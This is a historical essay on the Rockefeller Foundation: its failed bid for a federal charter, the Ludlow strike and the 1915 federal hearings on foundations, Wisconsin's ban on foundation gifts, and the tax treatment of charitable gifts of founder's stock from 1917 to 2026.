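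Edward Devine, who edited the social workers' magazine *The Survey*, was a more sympathetic critic. He praised Rockefeller's generosity but warned about "the brutal power of concentrated wealth", even inside a foundation, as HistPhil's *Philanthropy and the quest for Civic Competence* (2015) recounts. He pointed out that the endowment would stay untaxed for ever. He wanted the government to have a say in choosing the trustees, and he wanted the foundation to spend its income every year and close after a century or so.

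Murphy answered the critics at a Senate hearing and in the press. He defended the broad purpose by telling the senators that "the charities of the fourteenth century are not the charities of the twentieth". He argued that constituents would pressure officials on the board to make particular grants. His best argument was that the bill let Congress amend or repeal the charter at any time, so Congress could take the fund back if trustees misused it. But a future Congress would have to notice the misuse and assemble a majority against a rich institution with many grateful recipients, whereas Devine's proposals would have imposed limits in advance.

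### The concessions

Early in 1911 Murphy and Gallinger rewrote the bill and gave Devine most of what he had asked for. They also added a limit on size.

The proposed charter capped the foundation's assets at about $100 million. Newspapers had been reporting that Rockefeller would give $1 billion, at a time when the entire federal budget was $694 million, and the cap calmed fears of a fortune that size. It would not have constrained him at first, since he had set aside only about half the permitted amount, but his gifts would have exceeded it within a few years. He gave the foundation $100 million in its first year and another $82.8 million in 1919. According to figures in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Charter*, its stocks and bonds alone were worth about $194 million at market prices by January 1929.

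**Spending all income.** The trustees would have to spend each year's interest and dividends rather than add them to the endowment. Murphy had already told Devine that this would make little difference, because Rockefeller was receiving 400 to 500 requests a day and the trustees would always have more good applications than money. If he was right, the rule would mainly have restrained a later board that preferred building the endowment to giving money away.

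After 50 years the foundation would have to spend its capital as well as its income, although two-thirds of its directors could extend this deadline to 100 years if Congress agreed. For a foundation created in 1913, the deadline would have fallen in 1963, or in 2013 at the latest. The need for Congress's consent might have mattered more than either date, because directors who wanted an extension would have had a reason to stay on good terms with Congress for half a century.

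A majority of nine people could reject any new trustee of the foundation. Four were public officials: the President, the Chief Justice, the President of the Senate and the Speaker of the House. The other five were the presidents of Harvard, Yale, Columbia, Johns Hopkins and the University of Chicago. Since a veto needed five votes, the university presidents could block a trustee on their own, but the officials needed at least one of them to join. All five universities might want the foundation's money, and Rockefeller had founded the University of Chicago, whose president, Harry Pratt Judson, later became one of the foundation's incorporators. The officials could have stopped a scandalous appointment if the universities agreed, but they would have had little control over ordinary ones.

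These were still large concessions by the standards of the time, and Abrahamson and colleagues call them "extraordinary". They dealt with the foundation's size, lifespan and board, but did not narrow its purposes or prevent it from owning Standard Oil shares, the points that troubled its strongest opponents. Gallinger told Murphy that the changes had made no impression on Heyburn.

### Wickersham, Taft and the defeat of the bill

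Attorney General George Wickersham was in charge of the case against Standard Oil. In February 1911 he wrote to President William Howard Taft that the influence of a few men controlling such a fund, for such indefinite purposes, might be "in the highest degree corrupt". He also thought it would be inconsistent for Congress to help Rockefeller create a permanent institution in his own name while the government was trying in court "to destroy the great combination of wealth" he had built. Taft agreed, and called the bill "the proposed act to incorporate John D. Rockefeller".

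Wickersham's objection to the foundation's power would apply whatever the Supreme Court decided, but his objection to the inconsistency of chartering it during the antitrust case would lapse once the case was over. Taft seems to have cared more about the inconsistency. At a secret lunch in April 1911, he told Rockefeller Jr., his wife Abby and Senator Aldrich that the bill had little chance until the Court had ruled. Rockefeller Jr. found the President "most agreeable and kindly", and the family stopped pressing the bill.

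On 15 May 1911, the Court unanimously upheld the dissolution, rejecting the company's argument that it had built its business through legal contracts that the Sherman Act did not forbid. The dissolution split the business into 34 companies, by the Supreme Court Historical Society's count. Rockefeller Jr. then asked Gates and Murphy to get the bill moving again. He wanted people to know that the family had held it back to avoid seeming to interfere with the Court.

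The political mood was still hostile, although the *New York Times* and the Chicago *Record-Herald* supported the charter and Murphy thought public opinion was "practically unanimous" in his favor. In December 1911 Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin, who was challenging Taft for the Republican nomination, attacked the trusts in a speech in Cleveland, where Rockefeller had founded Standard Oil. The Senate was also preparing to investigate whether Standard Oil and other companies had bribed public officials.

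For the last attempt, the family replaced its lobbyist, Murphy, with Jerome Greene, a former Harvard administrator, and started in the House of Representatives. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 1912, but House leaders did not bring it to a vote. In May, Greene sent nearly sixty telegrams asking friends around the country to write to the Speaker. In *Will Ask for a Charter*, a newspaper report from just before the vote, Greene presented the foundation as, among other things, a "clearing house" for the begging letters that rich men received. According to HistPhil, one representative jumped up and down shouting "Viper!" during the House debates.

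The House passed the bill on 20 January 1913 by 152 votes to 65. Federal charters were routine for uncontroversial applicants, and the Congressional Record (1913) shows that the House received Senate bills that same day to incorporate the National Institute of Arts and Letters and the American Academy of Arts and Letters.

By then Heyburn had died and the antitrust case had ended. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in February by 10 votes to 4, and Taft now seemed willing to sign it. But the session was nearly over, and the Senate was sitting day and night to pass its spending bills. Greene offered the remaining opponents further amendments but could not get a vote before Congress adjourned. When Woodrow Wilson took office in March and the Democrats gained control of both houses, Murphy advised the family to stop seeking a federal charter.

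The House of Representatives approved the charter by more than two to one, every committee that reported on it was favourable, and the Senate never voted it down. The bill failed because a determined minority could delay it in the Senate, and the lawsuit helped that minority in 1910 and 1911 by giving the administration a reason to stand aside. Heyburn might still have blocked the bill without the lawsuit, but Taft's change of position after the ruling suggests that the case deprived the family of the President's support when they most needed it.

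### The New York charter

Murphy took a new bill to Albany, where the legislature passed it with little public reaction. Governor William Sulzer signed it on 14 May 1913. Murphy had feared that a defeat in Congress would make New York harder to persuade, but it did not.

The new charter contained none of the four concessions. It allowed the foundation to hold property "without limitation as to amount or value", subject only to limits that the legislature might set later. The trustees could spend or save the income as they judged best, and the foundation could exist indefinitely. The nine incorporators would write the constitution that governed the choice of trustees. Rockefeller, his son, Gates, Murphy and Greene were five of the nine. The main restriction was that no officer, member or employee could profit from the foundation beyond reasonable pay.

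The opponents in Congress had therefore blocked a foundation with some public controls and ended up with one that had almost none. Heyburn and Wickersham could have replied that refusing was still right, because a federal charter would have given Rockefeller's fund the nation's approval, and the controls were too weak to justify that. Devine had more reason to be disappointed, because he had won most of his argument but did not get the result he wanted once the family could take its money to a state that asked for less.

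The foundation's own histories present the defeat as lucky. In her preface to *Beyond Charity* (Abrahamson 2013), Judith Rodin, then the foundation's president, writes that the bill would have made it "a stepchild of the government". She thinks American philanthropy might then have developed with much less freedom, if at all. This probably exaggerates the stakes. The Russell Sage Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation already had New York charters, which Murphy used as models, and later donors could also have sought state charters, whatever Congress had imposed on Rockefeller. Congress could still tax and investigate the foundation under a state charter.

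### What the break-up did to Rockefeller's fortune

The dissolution order required Standard Oil of New Jersey to distribute its subsidiaries' shares to its own shareholders. Rockefeller lost the single company that had controlled the subsidiaries and received a proportional stake in each of them. Investors then bid up the shares.

Abrahamson puts Rockefeller's wealth at $200 million at the start of the century and at a peak of $1 billion in September 1916, when he became the first billionaire. The Rockefeller Archive Center thinks he was already worth about $1 billion by 1913. By either account his fortune grew about fivefold. The break-up did not cause all of this growth, since the starting figure predates the ruling by a decade and the spread of the car was increasing demand for petrol throughout the period. But losing the case did not make Rockefeller poorer. The $182.8 million he gave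 the foundation by 1919 was less than a fifth of his peak wealth.

The 1911 antitrust ruling was at least a partial victory for people angry at Standard Oil's power over prices and competitors. But Rockefeller's fortune was larger in 1913 than in 1906, which gave people who resented its size more reason for anger.

### Was the foundation a shield?

Heyburn and others suspected that the foundation was a device to protect Standard Oil from the antitrust law. If so, it failed. The lawsuit delayed the charter, but there is no sign that the request for one slowed the government, which won in two courts and obtained the dissolution it had asked for. Taft devoted his annual message of December 1911 entirely to antitrust law and defended the rulings against Standard Oil and American Tobacco, as the McHenry Plaindealer (1911) reported. He also asked Congress for additional legislation.

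The ruling did help big business in one way. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act prohibited only "unreasonable" restraints of trade, a test known as the rule of reason, so later defendants could argue that their conduct was reasonable. But the Court found that Standard Oil failed the test, and nothing connects the justices' reasoning to Rockefeller's philanthropy or to his charter bill, which was then stuck in the Senate.

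The Rockefellers may have wanted the gift to protect them, even though it did not. Rockefeller Jr. met President Taft privately while the case was before the Supreme Court, which would look improper today. But according to the foundation's history, he asked for the charter, and he accepted Taft's advice to wait. If the family had wanted to use the gift to influence the Court, that was the time to publicize it, but they went quiet.

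The dates also make it hard to argue that the lawsuit caused the plan. Rockefeller called on rich men to "erect a foundation, a trust" in a speech at the University of Chicago in 1899, seven years before the lawsuit and three years before Ida Tarbell's articles began. He founded his medical research institute in 1901 and his education board soon afterwards. Gates proposed the general foundation in 1905, according to *Rockefeller Foundation Is Founded* (Paradowski, 2023).

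The dates are weaker evidence against the broader claim that hostility in general encouraged Rockefeller to give in this way. In 1892 an Ohio court had ordered an earlier version of the Standard Oil trust to dissolve, so he had already faced legal opposition when he gave his speech. Gates made his proposal in the same year as Roosevelt's investigation and the tainted money dispute, which may have made the idea more urgent.

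The political motive is clearest in the decision to ask Congress for a charter. The family could probably have had one from New York in 1908 and started giving money away five years earlier. The public contest that Gates had wanted led to three years of newspaper stories about whether Rockefeller's money was dangerous. The foundation's trustees first met on 22 May 1913, under a New York charter.

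## The Ludlow killings, the federal inquiry and the retreat from controversy, 1914–1930

The Rockefeller Foundation was four months old when coal miners in southern Colorado went on strike against a company that the Rockefeller family controlled. Opponents of the federal charter had worried mainly that the foundation would defend Standard Oil. By January 1915 a federal commission was asking whether the foundation had sided with its founder against his workers, and some of the commissioners wanted to close it.

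### The strike and the Rockefeller stake

The strike against the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company began in September 1913. Fink (1996) estimates in *Expert Advice* that it involved 10,000 workers' families. The company owned their homes, paid them in scrip that only its own stores accepted, and controlled the local courts and county government. Colorado's mines killed workers at twice the rate of any other state's. The miners wanted the company to recognise the United Mine Workers as their union, but managers refused to meet the union's representatives. Thousands of strikers and their families spent the winter in tents.

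The Rockefellers held about 40% of the company's stock, and a witness later argued that this was too little for control. The lawyer Samuel Untermyer called that argument "preposterous", because a large shareholder could always collect the votes of small ones through their brokers. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who managed the family's interests, eventually admitted that he could appoint and remove the company's directors.

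Governor Elias Ammons sent in the National Guard in October 1913, supposedly as a neutral force. The troops lodged on company property, and their officers protected strikebreakers. A company executive, L. M. Bowers, wrote to Rockefeller Jr. that he had got "our little cowboy Governor whipped into line". The following spring the state organised a new militia unit, Troop A, largely from the company's mine guards, clerks and other staff.

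On 20 April 1914 militiamen attacked the strikers' tent colony at Ludlow with a machine gun, and the tents burned. Two women and eleven children suffocated in a cellar the strikers had dug under a tent. A military commission concluded that men had deliberately poured oil on tents and lit them. Fink puts the attack's death toll at 53, higher than most counts. Fighting spread across the coalfield until federal troops arrived on 28 April. Estimates of deaths in the whole conflict run from 69 to 199, according to Canadiana's *The Canadian Prime Minister Who Saved The Richest Family In America*.

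Earlier that month, a congressman had asked Rockefeller Jr. whether he would keep the camps non-union even if it cost him all his property and killed all his employees. "It is a great principle," he answered. He believed that he was protecting contented workers from outside interference, but his answer sounded much worse after Ludlow. The American Social History Project's *Testimony of John D. Rockefeller* places this exchange in a later inquiry, though historians usually date it to a House subcommittee hearing before the attack.

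### Ivy Lee, Mackenzie King and the Colorado Plan

Rockefeller Jr. first turned to publicity, hiring Ivy Lee, a former journalist and pioneer of public relations, to put the company's case. Lee circulated a claim that the women and children at Ludlow had died because they carelessly knocked over a stove. He also distributed a sermon in which a Brooklyn minister, Newell Dwight Hillis, wrongly stated that the mine operators had offered to recognise the union. Every student at Cornell University received a copy. Lee also drafted a letter about the strike for Governor Ammons to send to President Wilson, although Rockefeller Jr. testified that the governor never knew about it.

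This campaign gave the family's critics more to complain about. The novelist Upton Sinclair called Lee "Poison Ivy". Lawyers, Guns & Money (2014) reports Lee's defence that he had told the truth "as the operators saw it". Federal investigators obtained the letters between Lee and Rockefeller Jr. within a year and read parts of them aloud.

In August 1914 the foundation's executive committee responded by appointing William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian minister of labour and future prime minister, to study industrial relations. The foundation created a new department for the work, although it had previously avoided controversial social questions. King soon went to Colorado to work out a way for the company and its miners to settle grievances.

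The result was an employee representation plan, known as the Colorado Plan, which Rockefeller Jr. presented in Colorado in the autumn of 1915. Miners elected representatives from among themselves to take complaints to managers and discuss working conditions with them. This gave miners a hearing they had not had before, but their representatives worked for the company they were bargaining with and had no independent union behind them. The miners had struck for union recognition, and the plan was a substitute for it.

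Lawyers, Guns & Money attributes the plan partly to Rockefeller Jr.'s embarrassment at the federal hearings. The hearings may have made him act faster, but the strike and the killings better explain why he wanted a plan, because King started work in October 1914, before Rockefeller Jr. had testified. Rockefeller Jr. promoted company unions for the rest of his life. In 1935, about twenty years after the plan began, Congress outlawed unions dominated by employers.

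### The conflict of interest

King was studying industrial unrest for a tax-exempt foundation while advising the founder's family on their own labour dispute. According to the letter that first invited him, Rockefeller Jr. and Jerome Greene, by then the foundation's secretary, wanted his help in their "purely corporate capacity as owners and directors of large industries". The federal Commission on Industrial Relations (1915), which investigated the affair, took this as evidence that the research had begun as a service to the Rockefeller businesses.

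When an employer funds research on labour relations through his own foundation, the findings can be distorted even if the researcher is honest. An employer who opposes unions is unlikely to choose an investigator who wants him to recognise one. The investigator knows who will decide whether to renew his contract. The foundation need not publish findings that embarrass the donor, so readers of a favourable report cannot tell what it left out. The hookworm campaign did not have this problem, because the Rockefellers' profits did not depend on what doctors learned about the disease.

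King's evidence to the commission did little to reassure anyone. He would not name his salary, say which union officials he had met in Colorado or discuss whether the miners had been right to strike. When the chairman, Frank Walsh, asked where he kept his notes, he agreed that it was "a dead secret". King had a respectable reason for some of this secrecy, since miners who talked to him might lose their jobs if the company found out. He also promised not to pass the facts he collected to Rockefeller Jr. or the foundation. But he could hardly present himself as a disinterested scholar after he had helped Rockefeller Jr. prepare for his first appearance before the commission and, along with Lee and Bowers, accompanied him to a later one.

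Charles McCarthy, the commission's research director, had known Rockefeller Jr. since college and had been urging him since before Ludlow to take an interest in social and industrial problems. He had suggested a better arrangement, in which the foundation would hand the money outright to a body on which both labour and business had representatives. He thought it would be "a great blessing" on those terms and perhaps "a great curse" otherwise. Rockefeller Jr. and his advisers replied that a scientific inquiry should not have to bend to public opinion, but their case was weaker because the scientist they had chosen was also helping the company.

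Some reformers defended the project. Paul Kellogg, the editor of the social workers' magazine *Survey*, praised King's record and argued that a private study had more time and money than a public commission, and no politicians trying to get their friends jobs on it. Walsh replied that Kellogg's "patrons and masters" must have made him publish this, since the Russell Sage and Carnegie foundations helped pay for the magazine. He offered no proof, but the exchange illustrates another drawback of foundation money. Even if Kellogg meant every word, his funding gave Walsh a way to dismiss him.

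### The hearings of 1915

Congress had created the Commission on Industrial Relations in August 1912, after a union bombing campaign destroyed the *Los Angeles Times* building. Its nine members included at least three employers and three representatives of organised labour. Walsh, a Kansas City lawyer with many friends in the unions, was a brilliant cross-examiner and did not pretend to be neutral. In October 1914, three months before he heard any testimony about foundations, he told McCarthy that he hoped to recommend outlawing the Rockefeller Foundation's activities.

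The commission opened its hearings on foundations in New York in January 1915, and the evidence eventually filled more than a thousand printed pages. Untermyer, one of the first witnesses, had led a congressional investigation of the "money trust", the small group of bankers thought to control American credit. *Would Hit the Size of Foundations*, a newspaper report of his testimony, describes him as a moderate critic who thought the foundations were ably managed but the law gave them too much freedom. He proposed federal charters, a limit on size, a ban on saving up income, and government representatives to join the boards as existing trustees retired.

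In 1911, while seeking a federal charter, Rockefeller's own advisers had offered Congress a size limit, a spending rule and a public veto over trustees. Untermyer would have gone further on control by putting government representatives on the board, but he was more lenient on duration and would have let foundations exist forever.

Walsh wanted Rockefeller Jr. to say what the foundation could legally do with its money. According to *No Danger of Future Trouble*, a report of the hearing on 27 January, when it was suggested that foundations might come to dominate churches and schools as militarism had dominated Germany, Rockefeller Jr. answered that Americans would never tolerate it and that the foundations had no such idea. He saw no danger that the directors a hundred years later would be worse men than the present ones. He was trusting people he could not know, and he did not answer Untermyer's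 point that the law should limit what they could do.

Walsh learned more by giving specific examples. He asked whether the foundation could spend its money on propaganda for trade unions, and Rockefeller Jr. thought not, though he had not considered the question. Walsh then asked whether it could pay to circulate a speech in which King opposed proposals by an official of the mine workers' union, and Rockefeller Jr. thought it could. He had implied, perhaps without noticing, that the foundation could campaign against a union but not for one.

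Andrew Carnegie testified on 5 February (The Online Books Page, *More about United States. Commission on Industrial Relations*). He had a much easier time, although he had founded several large endowments and men had died at his Homestead mill in 1892. He told the commission that he had been in Scotland during the strike. Lawyers, Guns & Money calls this a lie, because he had ordered Henry Clay Frick to break the union while he was away. But Homestead had happened more than twenty years earlier, and Carnegie had sold his steel company in 1901. The commission heard the Rockefellers' case in the same weeks as it heard Mary Petrucci, who had fled her burning tent at Ludlow and whose children had died (We Never Forget, *Hellraisers Journal*).

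Rockefeller Jr. made a good impression in January, when he accepted unions in principle and blamed managers further down for any abuses. The journalist Walter Lippmann thought him a "weak despot" ruled by his own bureaucracy. But in May, Walsh recalled him to Washington and questioned him for three days about his letters. History Matters' *In the Hot Seat* reprints the *New York Times* reports, in which Rockefeller admitted approving of how his managers had dealt with Governor Ammons. When Walsh offered him a photograph of a boy killed at Ludlow, he put up his hands and declined to look at it.

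Walsh also used the hearings to ask whether the family's gifts had bought support during the strike. James Brewster, a law professor who had represented the strikers, charged that two Colorado colleges had each received $100,000 as a reward after their presidents backed the company. Rockefeller Jr. said he resented the suggestion. Like the older complaint that Rockefeller's money bought silence, the charge was hard to prove, since a college president might have sided with the company anyway. Brewster lost his post at the state university that June, after the mine operators had publicly demanded his dismissal.

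Two commissioners, Harris Weinstock and Florence Harriman, told Walsh privately that he appeared hostile to the witness, but Walsh carried on as before. He had shown that Rockefeller Jr. was far more involved in the strike than he had claimed, but he had also lost the confidence of colleagues whose votes he would need.

### Three plans for the foundations

The commission's staff, led by McCarthy's successor as research director, Basil Manly, wrote the main report. They calculated that the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations held at least $250 million and had an annual income of at least $13.5 million, at least twice what the federal government spent on education and social service. Most trustees of the Rockefeller funds were salaried employees of Rockefeller or his foundations. The funds were also large investors in the companies whose labour policies King might study. The staff thought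 this "must inevitably" colour the foundations' policies.

The inquiry's staff had some evidence that recipients changed their behaviour. Several colleges had given up their church affiliations to qualify for Carnegie money and professors' pensions. The staff inferred that a college willing to abandon its religious ties would give way even more easily on anything else. That does not follow, because a college might regard its denominational label as a formality and still refuse to let a donor choose what its economists taught. The pensions do show that a foundation could change many colleges at once by setting conditions, without giving orders to any of them.

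Manly's staff would have liked to recommend abolishing the large general-purpose foundations, but they could not find a definition that separated them from other charities. They proposed instead that any non-profit corporation with more than one specific function and more than $1 million must obtain a federal charter. The charter would:

- cap its funds, at no more than the largest amount any such body then held
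- list its permitted activities exactly
- stop it from adding unspent income to its endowment, or from spending more than a tenth of its capital in a year
- open its accounts to inspection and require public reports
- make it tell Congress about any new line of work and wait six months before starting.

Rockefeller had failed to get a federal charter in 1913 because his opponents thought it too great a favour, but the staff now wanted to impose one on his foundation to restrain it. The waiting period would have mattered most after Ludlow, because the foundation could not have sent King to Colorado until Congress and the unions had heard about it. The wait would also have slowed the response to an epidemic or a famine, unless the charter already covered such work.

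Walsh signed the staff report but wanted to go further. He and two of the labour commissioners, John Lennon and James O'Connell, said the foundation's money consisted of wages that Rockefeller and his associates had withheld through "economic pressure, violation of law, cunning and violence". They wanted Congress to end the foundation's activities and New York to revoke its charter. If the money then passed to the state, they said, it should pay for public works, employment agencies, and sickness and accident funds for workers. New Castle's streetcar workers had made the same argument about Carnegie's libraries in 1901, but they had only asked their town to refuse a gift, not to confiscate one.

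John Commons, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote a rival report with Harriman. They refused to endorse the staff's findings because employers and others affected had not had a chance to criticise them. They wanted a full investigation of foundations before any legislation. They believed that private endowments often tried out useful work that governments later took over, and that legislatures could correct abuses by changing charters.

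Commons and Harriman, however, thought that the government should neither subsidise the foundations nor accept their help, and should treat them as competitors. They proposed a federal inheritance tax, rising to 15% on the part of an estate above $1 million, to pay for a national social welfare fund. If the public fund did the work better, private charity would become unnecessary. Commons's own post at Wisconsin had depended on private gifts, including a small Carnegie grant.

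The three plans differed in tone, but their supporters all thought the government should do much more of what the foundations were doing. They disagreed about what to do with the foundations in the meantime.

### Why none of it became law

Four of the nine commissioners, Walsh and the three labour members, signed the staff report. One of the labour members, Austin Garretson of the railway conductors, did not join the call to liquidate the Rockefeller Foundation, so only three commissioners supported it. The five who did not sign broadly favoured Commons's approach, but the employers among them also wrote their own report. A congressman who wanted to do nothing could point out that the commission had not agreed on anything.

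Walsh was partly to blame. After quarrelling with McCarthy over the budget, he dismissed him early in 1915, using McCarthy's friendship with Rockefeller Jr. against him. Several of the researchers who knew how to draft workable legislation lost their jobs or resigned. Walsh was delighted to be rid of the Wisconsin experts, whom he regarded as bill-drafters with little feeling for workers, but he needed bills as well as publicity. Fink argues that he also needed a mass movement behind him, which he never had.

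Walsh had made enemies in Congress too. When he announced hearings in the South, Senator Hoke Smith of Georgia tried to cut the commission's budget by three-quarters. Smith lost the vote, and Walsh held some of his most pro-labour hearings in Georgia, but the commission still had to keep asking a suspicious Congress for money.

The proposals were also hard to turn into law. The staff's definition would probably have covered many universities and religious charities, which had supporters in every state. New York had chartered the Rockefeller Foundation, so Congress could not revoke the charter, and Walsh's group admitted that federal law might reach only some of the foundation's activities. The Rockefellers had avoided the conditions that Congress might have attached to a charter in 1913, which made later federal control much harder.

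Congress agreed to print the report and all the testimony, in a resolution that appears in the Commission on Industrial Relations (1916) edition, but it passed no law to control foundations. In 1917 it instead began to subsidise gifts to charity through the income tax deduction.

### Back to medicine

Labour research had been an exception in the foundation's programme. The trustees had set up an international health commission in 1913, and McCarthy had praised the family's "health work" in a letter to Rockefeller Jr. in October 1914. Their interest in medicine therefore predated the hearings, which gave them a strong reason to stay with it. The trustees did not build on King's study after it ended. They put their largest sums into public health campaigns and medical education, and in 1916 they agreed to pay for a school of public health at Johns Hopkins University.

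Medicine suited a foundation that wanted fewer enemies. A cure took no money from employers or bargaining power from unions, and other scientists could check whether it worked. Rockefeller Jr. continued to promote company unions, but no longer through the foundation.

Foundations continued to fund some social research, but in the 1920s they increasingly did so through independent bodies such as the American Council of Learned Societies and the Social Science Research Council, whose committees of academics chose the projects. Fink, citing the sociologists Edward Silva and Sheila Slaughter, treats this as a consequence of Walsh's attack. A scholar funded this way did not have to deal with a donor, and a critic could not produce a letter in which the donor had hired him. This reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it, because the foundation still decided whether to give the committee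 another grant.

### How much the change of field mattered

The foundation's critics were quieter in the 1920s. Its new caution was one of several possible reasons, and another was that the war had given two of the foundation's fiercest opponents other work. The commission delivered its report in August 1915, a year into the European war. In 1918, after the United States had entered the war, Walsh became joint chairman of the War Labor Board, where he settled disputes with the kind of official machinery he had ridiculed in 1915. His friend George Creel, a journalist who had called the Rockefellers accessories to murder, took charge of government propaganda.

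Union membership fell sharply after 1920, and most of the decade was prosperous. Prosperity made large fortunes easier to tolerate, and weaker unions had less power to make politicians care about Ludlow.

Congress ignored the commission's proposals in 1915 and 1916, before American troops went to war, before the boom and before the foundation had changed much. The commission's divisions and its weak support in Congress therefore explain that defeat better than the war, the boom or the foundation's move to medicine. Those later developments can at most help explain why nobody revived the proposals during the next decade.

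The people most directly affected showed little sign of having forgiven the family by the end of the war. Rockefeller Jr. and King drove to Ludlow in 1918, when the miners' union was dedicating a monument to the dead, and Rockefeller Jr. hoped to speak. *Memoires of a Massacre* (2005) reports that union leaders warned King because they feared an embarrassing or dangerous incident. The Rockefellers left without getting out of the car.

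### Wisconsin's ban on foundation money

The move to medicine was not enough to satisfy the unions. In July 1925 the Wisconsin State Federation of Labor censured the state university for accepting a $12,500 medical research grant from the General Education Board, the Rockefeller charity that Congress had chartered in 1903. Time magazine commented that few people took the censure seriously, since everyone expected labour organisations to dislike anything connected with Standard Oil.

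On 5 August a University of Wisconsin regent named Grady moved that the university accept no future gifts "from any incorporated Educational endowments or organizations of like character". Opponents tried to postpone the question until the next meeting but lost 8 to 7. The board then passed the ban 9 to 6, according to the University of Wisconsin Board of Regents' *Minutes of the regular meeting of the Board of Regents* (1925).

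The regents did not apply the ban to money they already had. Immediately after the vote, they approved a part-time research pharmacologist whose salary of $40 a month came from the General Education Board's fund. At the same meeting they also approved research posts paid for by a chemical company, a sugar company, an association of pea packers and the state's utility companies. A pea packer had a more direct interest in the results of research on plant disease than the General Education Board had in those of a medical experiment. The regents evidently objected more to large endowments, and probably to Rockefeller's in particular, than to private influence over research.

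Grady also had no objection to private organisations that supported research. The University of Wisconsin Board of Regents' *Regular Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1925) records that later that month he moved to approve a plan for the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, a non-profit corporation that would manage the results of university research. The foundation would earn money from the university's own discoveries, so it offered income that did not depend on a rich man's goodwill.

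The ban was a stronger rejection than most that Carnegie had met. Towns had usually turned down his libraries because they did not want to pay for the upkeep, whereas Wisconsin gave up money for work its own scientists wanted to do. The ban came eleven years after Ludlow, in the middle of the boom, which suggests that neither prosperity nor good medical research had ended the hostility where labour and progressive politicians were strong. But Wisconsin was unusual. It was the home state of Senator Robert La Follette, a leading enemy of the trusts, and other universities were taking foundation money freely.

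The regents reversed the ban in 1930. The reversal is weaker evidence of a change in public feeling than it appears, because two changed votes could have overturned the 9 to 6 majority. The stock market had also crashed the previous autumn, and a university worried about its income had a practical reason to drop a ban that cost it money. Still, the ban had lasted only five years, and in 1945 the Wisconsin Alumni Association helped create a permanent body to raise private money for the university.

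## Income and estate taxes and the foundation as a way to keep control, 1913–1950

Carnegie and Rockefeller had set up their main foundations before Congress enacted the income tax in October 1913 and the estate tax in September 1916, so tax avoidance cannot explain them. Rockefeller got no deduction for the first $100 million he gave, because nobody could subtract gifts from taxable income before 1917. By the late 1930s, however, an owner could use a foundation to spare his heirs an enormous tax bill and leave them in charge of the company.

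The first income and estate taxes were light. The top income tax rate in 1913 was 7%, according to *The Charitable Deduction for Individuals* (Crandall-Hollick, 2020), a history written for Congress. The estate tax started at 1% to 10% on estates above $50,000, and Congress raised the top rate to 15% in March 1917, according to an outline of the tax's history on the legal site JD Supra. John Commons and Florence Harriman had proposed the same top rate in 1915 to pay for a welfare fund, which Congress did not create.

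### The 1917 deduction

Senator Henry Hollis of New Hampshire, who was also a regent of the Smithsonian Institution, worried that the wartime income tax of 1917, with its top rate of 67%, would reduce donations to charities. He thought rich men gave from what they had left after buying everything they wanted, so they would cut donations first. "They will say, 'Charity begins at home,'" he told the Senate. The government would then have to support colleges and relief work itself during a war.

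Hollis also argued that the exemption was a good deal for the public. A college got all of a donated dollar, while the government would get only "a third or a quarter or a fifth" of it in tax. At the new top rate the Treasury would get 67 cents, so the public gained less from the richest donors' gifts than his fractions suggested.

This argument depends on what the donor would have done without the deduction. The Treasury loses 67 cents on each dollar he gives to a college, but the college gains from the deduction only if he would otherwise have kept the dollar. Carnegie and Rockefeller had given huge sums without a deduction, though they had never faced a 67% tax. Economists have since tried to measure the effect, mostly by studying modern donors. *Founders’ Fortunes and Philanthropy* reports a rough consensus that the deduction probably adds slightly more to giving than it costs in revenue,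 which narrowly supports Hollis.

Hollis suggested limiting the deduction to 20% of a donor's income so that rich men could not escape the income tax altogether. Congress set the limit at 15%. A man with a taxable income of $1 million could therefore deduct at most $150,000, which saved him about $100,000 at the top rate. The amendment passed unanimously.

Congress attached few conditions to the deduction and imposed none of the controls on foundations that the staff of the Commission on Industrial Relations had proposed two years earlier. But Hollis had argued for the deduction on the basis of the war's cost, so it looks more like a by-product of wartime taxes than a judgment on the commission's complaints. His reasoning lasted for decades. In 1938 a House report still maintained that the government was "compensated for the loss of revenue by its relief from financial burden".

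Congress soon made the terms more generous. In 1918 it let estates deduct gifts to charity, as the law firm Caplin & Drysdale records, and set no percentage limit. In 1924 it waived the 15% limit on income tax deductions for gifts for anyone who had given away more than 90% of their income that year and each of the previous ten. People called this the "Philadelphia nun" provision, after Katharine Drexel, an heiress who had become a nun and spent her inheritance on the poor.

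### The tax price of giving stock

Most industrial fortunes consisted of company shares, and a donor who gives shares can avoid two taxes. He deducts their full market value from his income, and he never pays capital gains tax on their rise in value because he never sells them. The charity is tax-exempt, so it can sell them without paying the tax either. In *Founders' Fortunes*, Duquette writes the cost of such a gift as:

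p* = 1 − τO − θτCG

- **p\*** is the tax price, meaning what the donor forgoes by giving away a dollar of stock instead of selling it and keeping the proceeds.
- **τO** is the tax rate on the donor's last dollar of ordinary income, such as salary. Each dollar deducted saves tax at this rate.
- **τCG** is the tax rate on capital gains.
- **θ** is the share of the stock's value that consists of untaxed gain. If a donor paid $40 for stock that is now worth $100, θ is 0.6.

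For someone who founded a company, θ is close to 1, because the shares cost almost nothing to acquire.

For most of the 1950s, the top income tax rate was 91% and the capital gains rate was 25%. A founder in the top bracket who sold $100 of such stock paid $25 in tax and kept $75. If he gave the stock to charity instead, he saved $91 in income tax. The tax price was 1 − 0.91 − 0.25, or −0.16, so he ended up $16 richer by giving than by selling, even if he didn't care about the charity. With a capital gains rate of 25%, this happened whenever his income tax rate was above 75%. Duquette finds that some founders were in the same position during the First World War.

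The tax arithmetic is very different in 2026. The top income tax rate is 37%, but the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026) explains that a law passed in July 2025 cuts top-bracket taxpayers' deductions by 2/37ths. Each dollar they deduct therefore saves them 35 cents, the same as in the next bracket down. The top federal rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8%, which combines a 20% capital gains tax and a 3.8% tax on investment income.

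| $100 of founder's stock | 1950s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept after selling | $75.00 | $76.20 |
| Tax saved by giving | $91.00 | $35.00 |
| Net cost of giving | −$16.00 | $41.20 |

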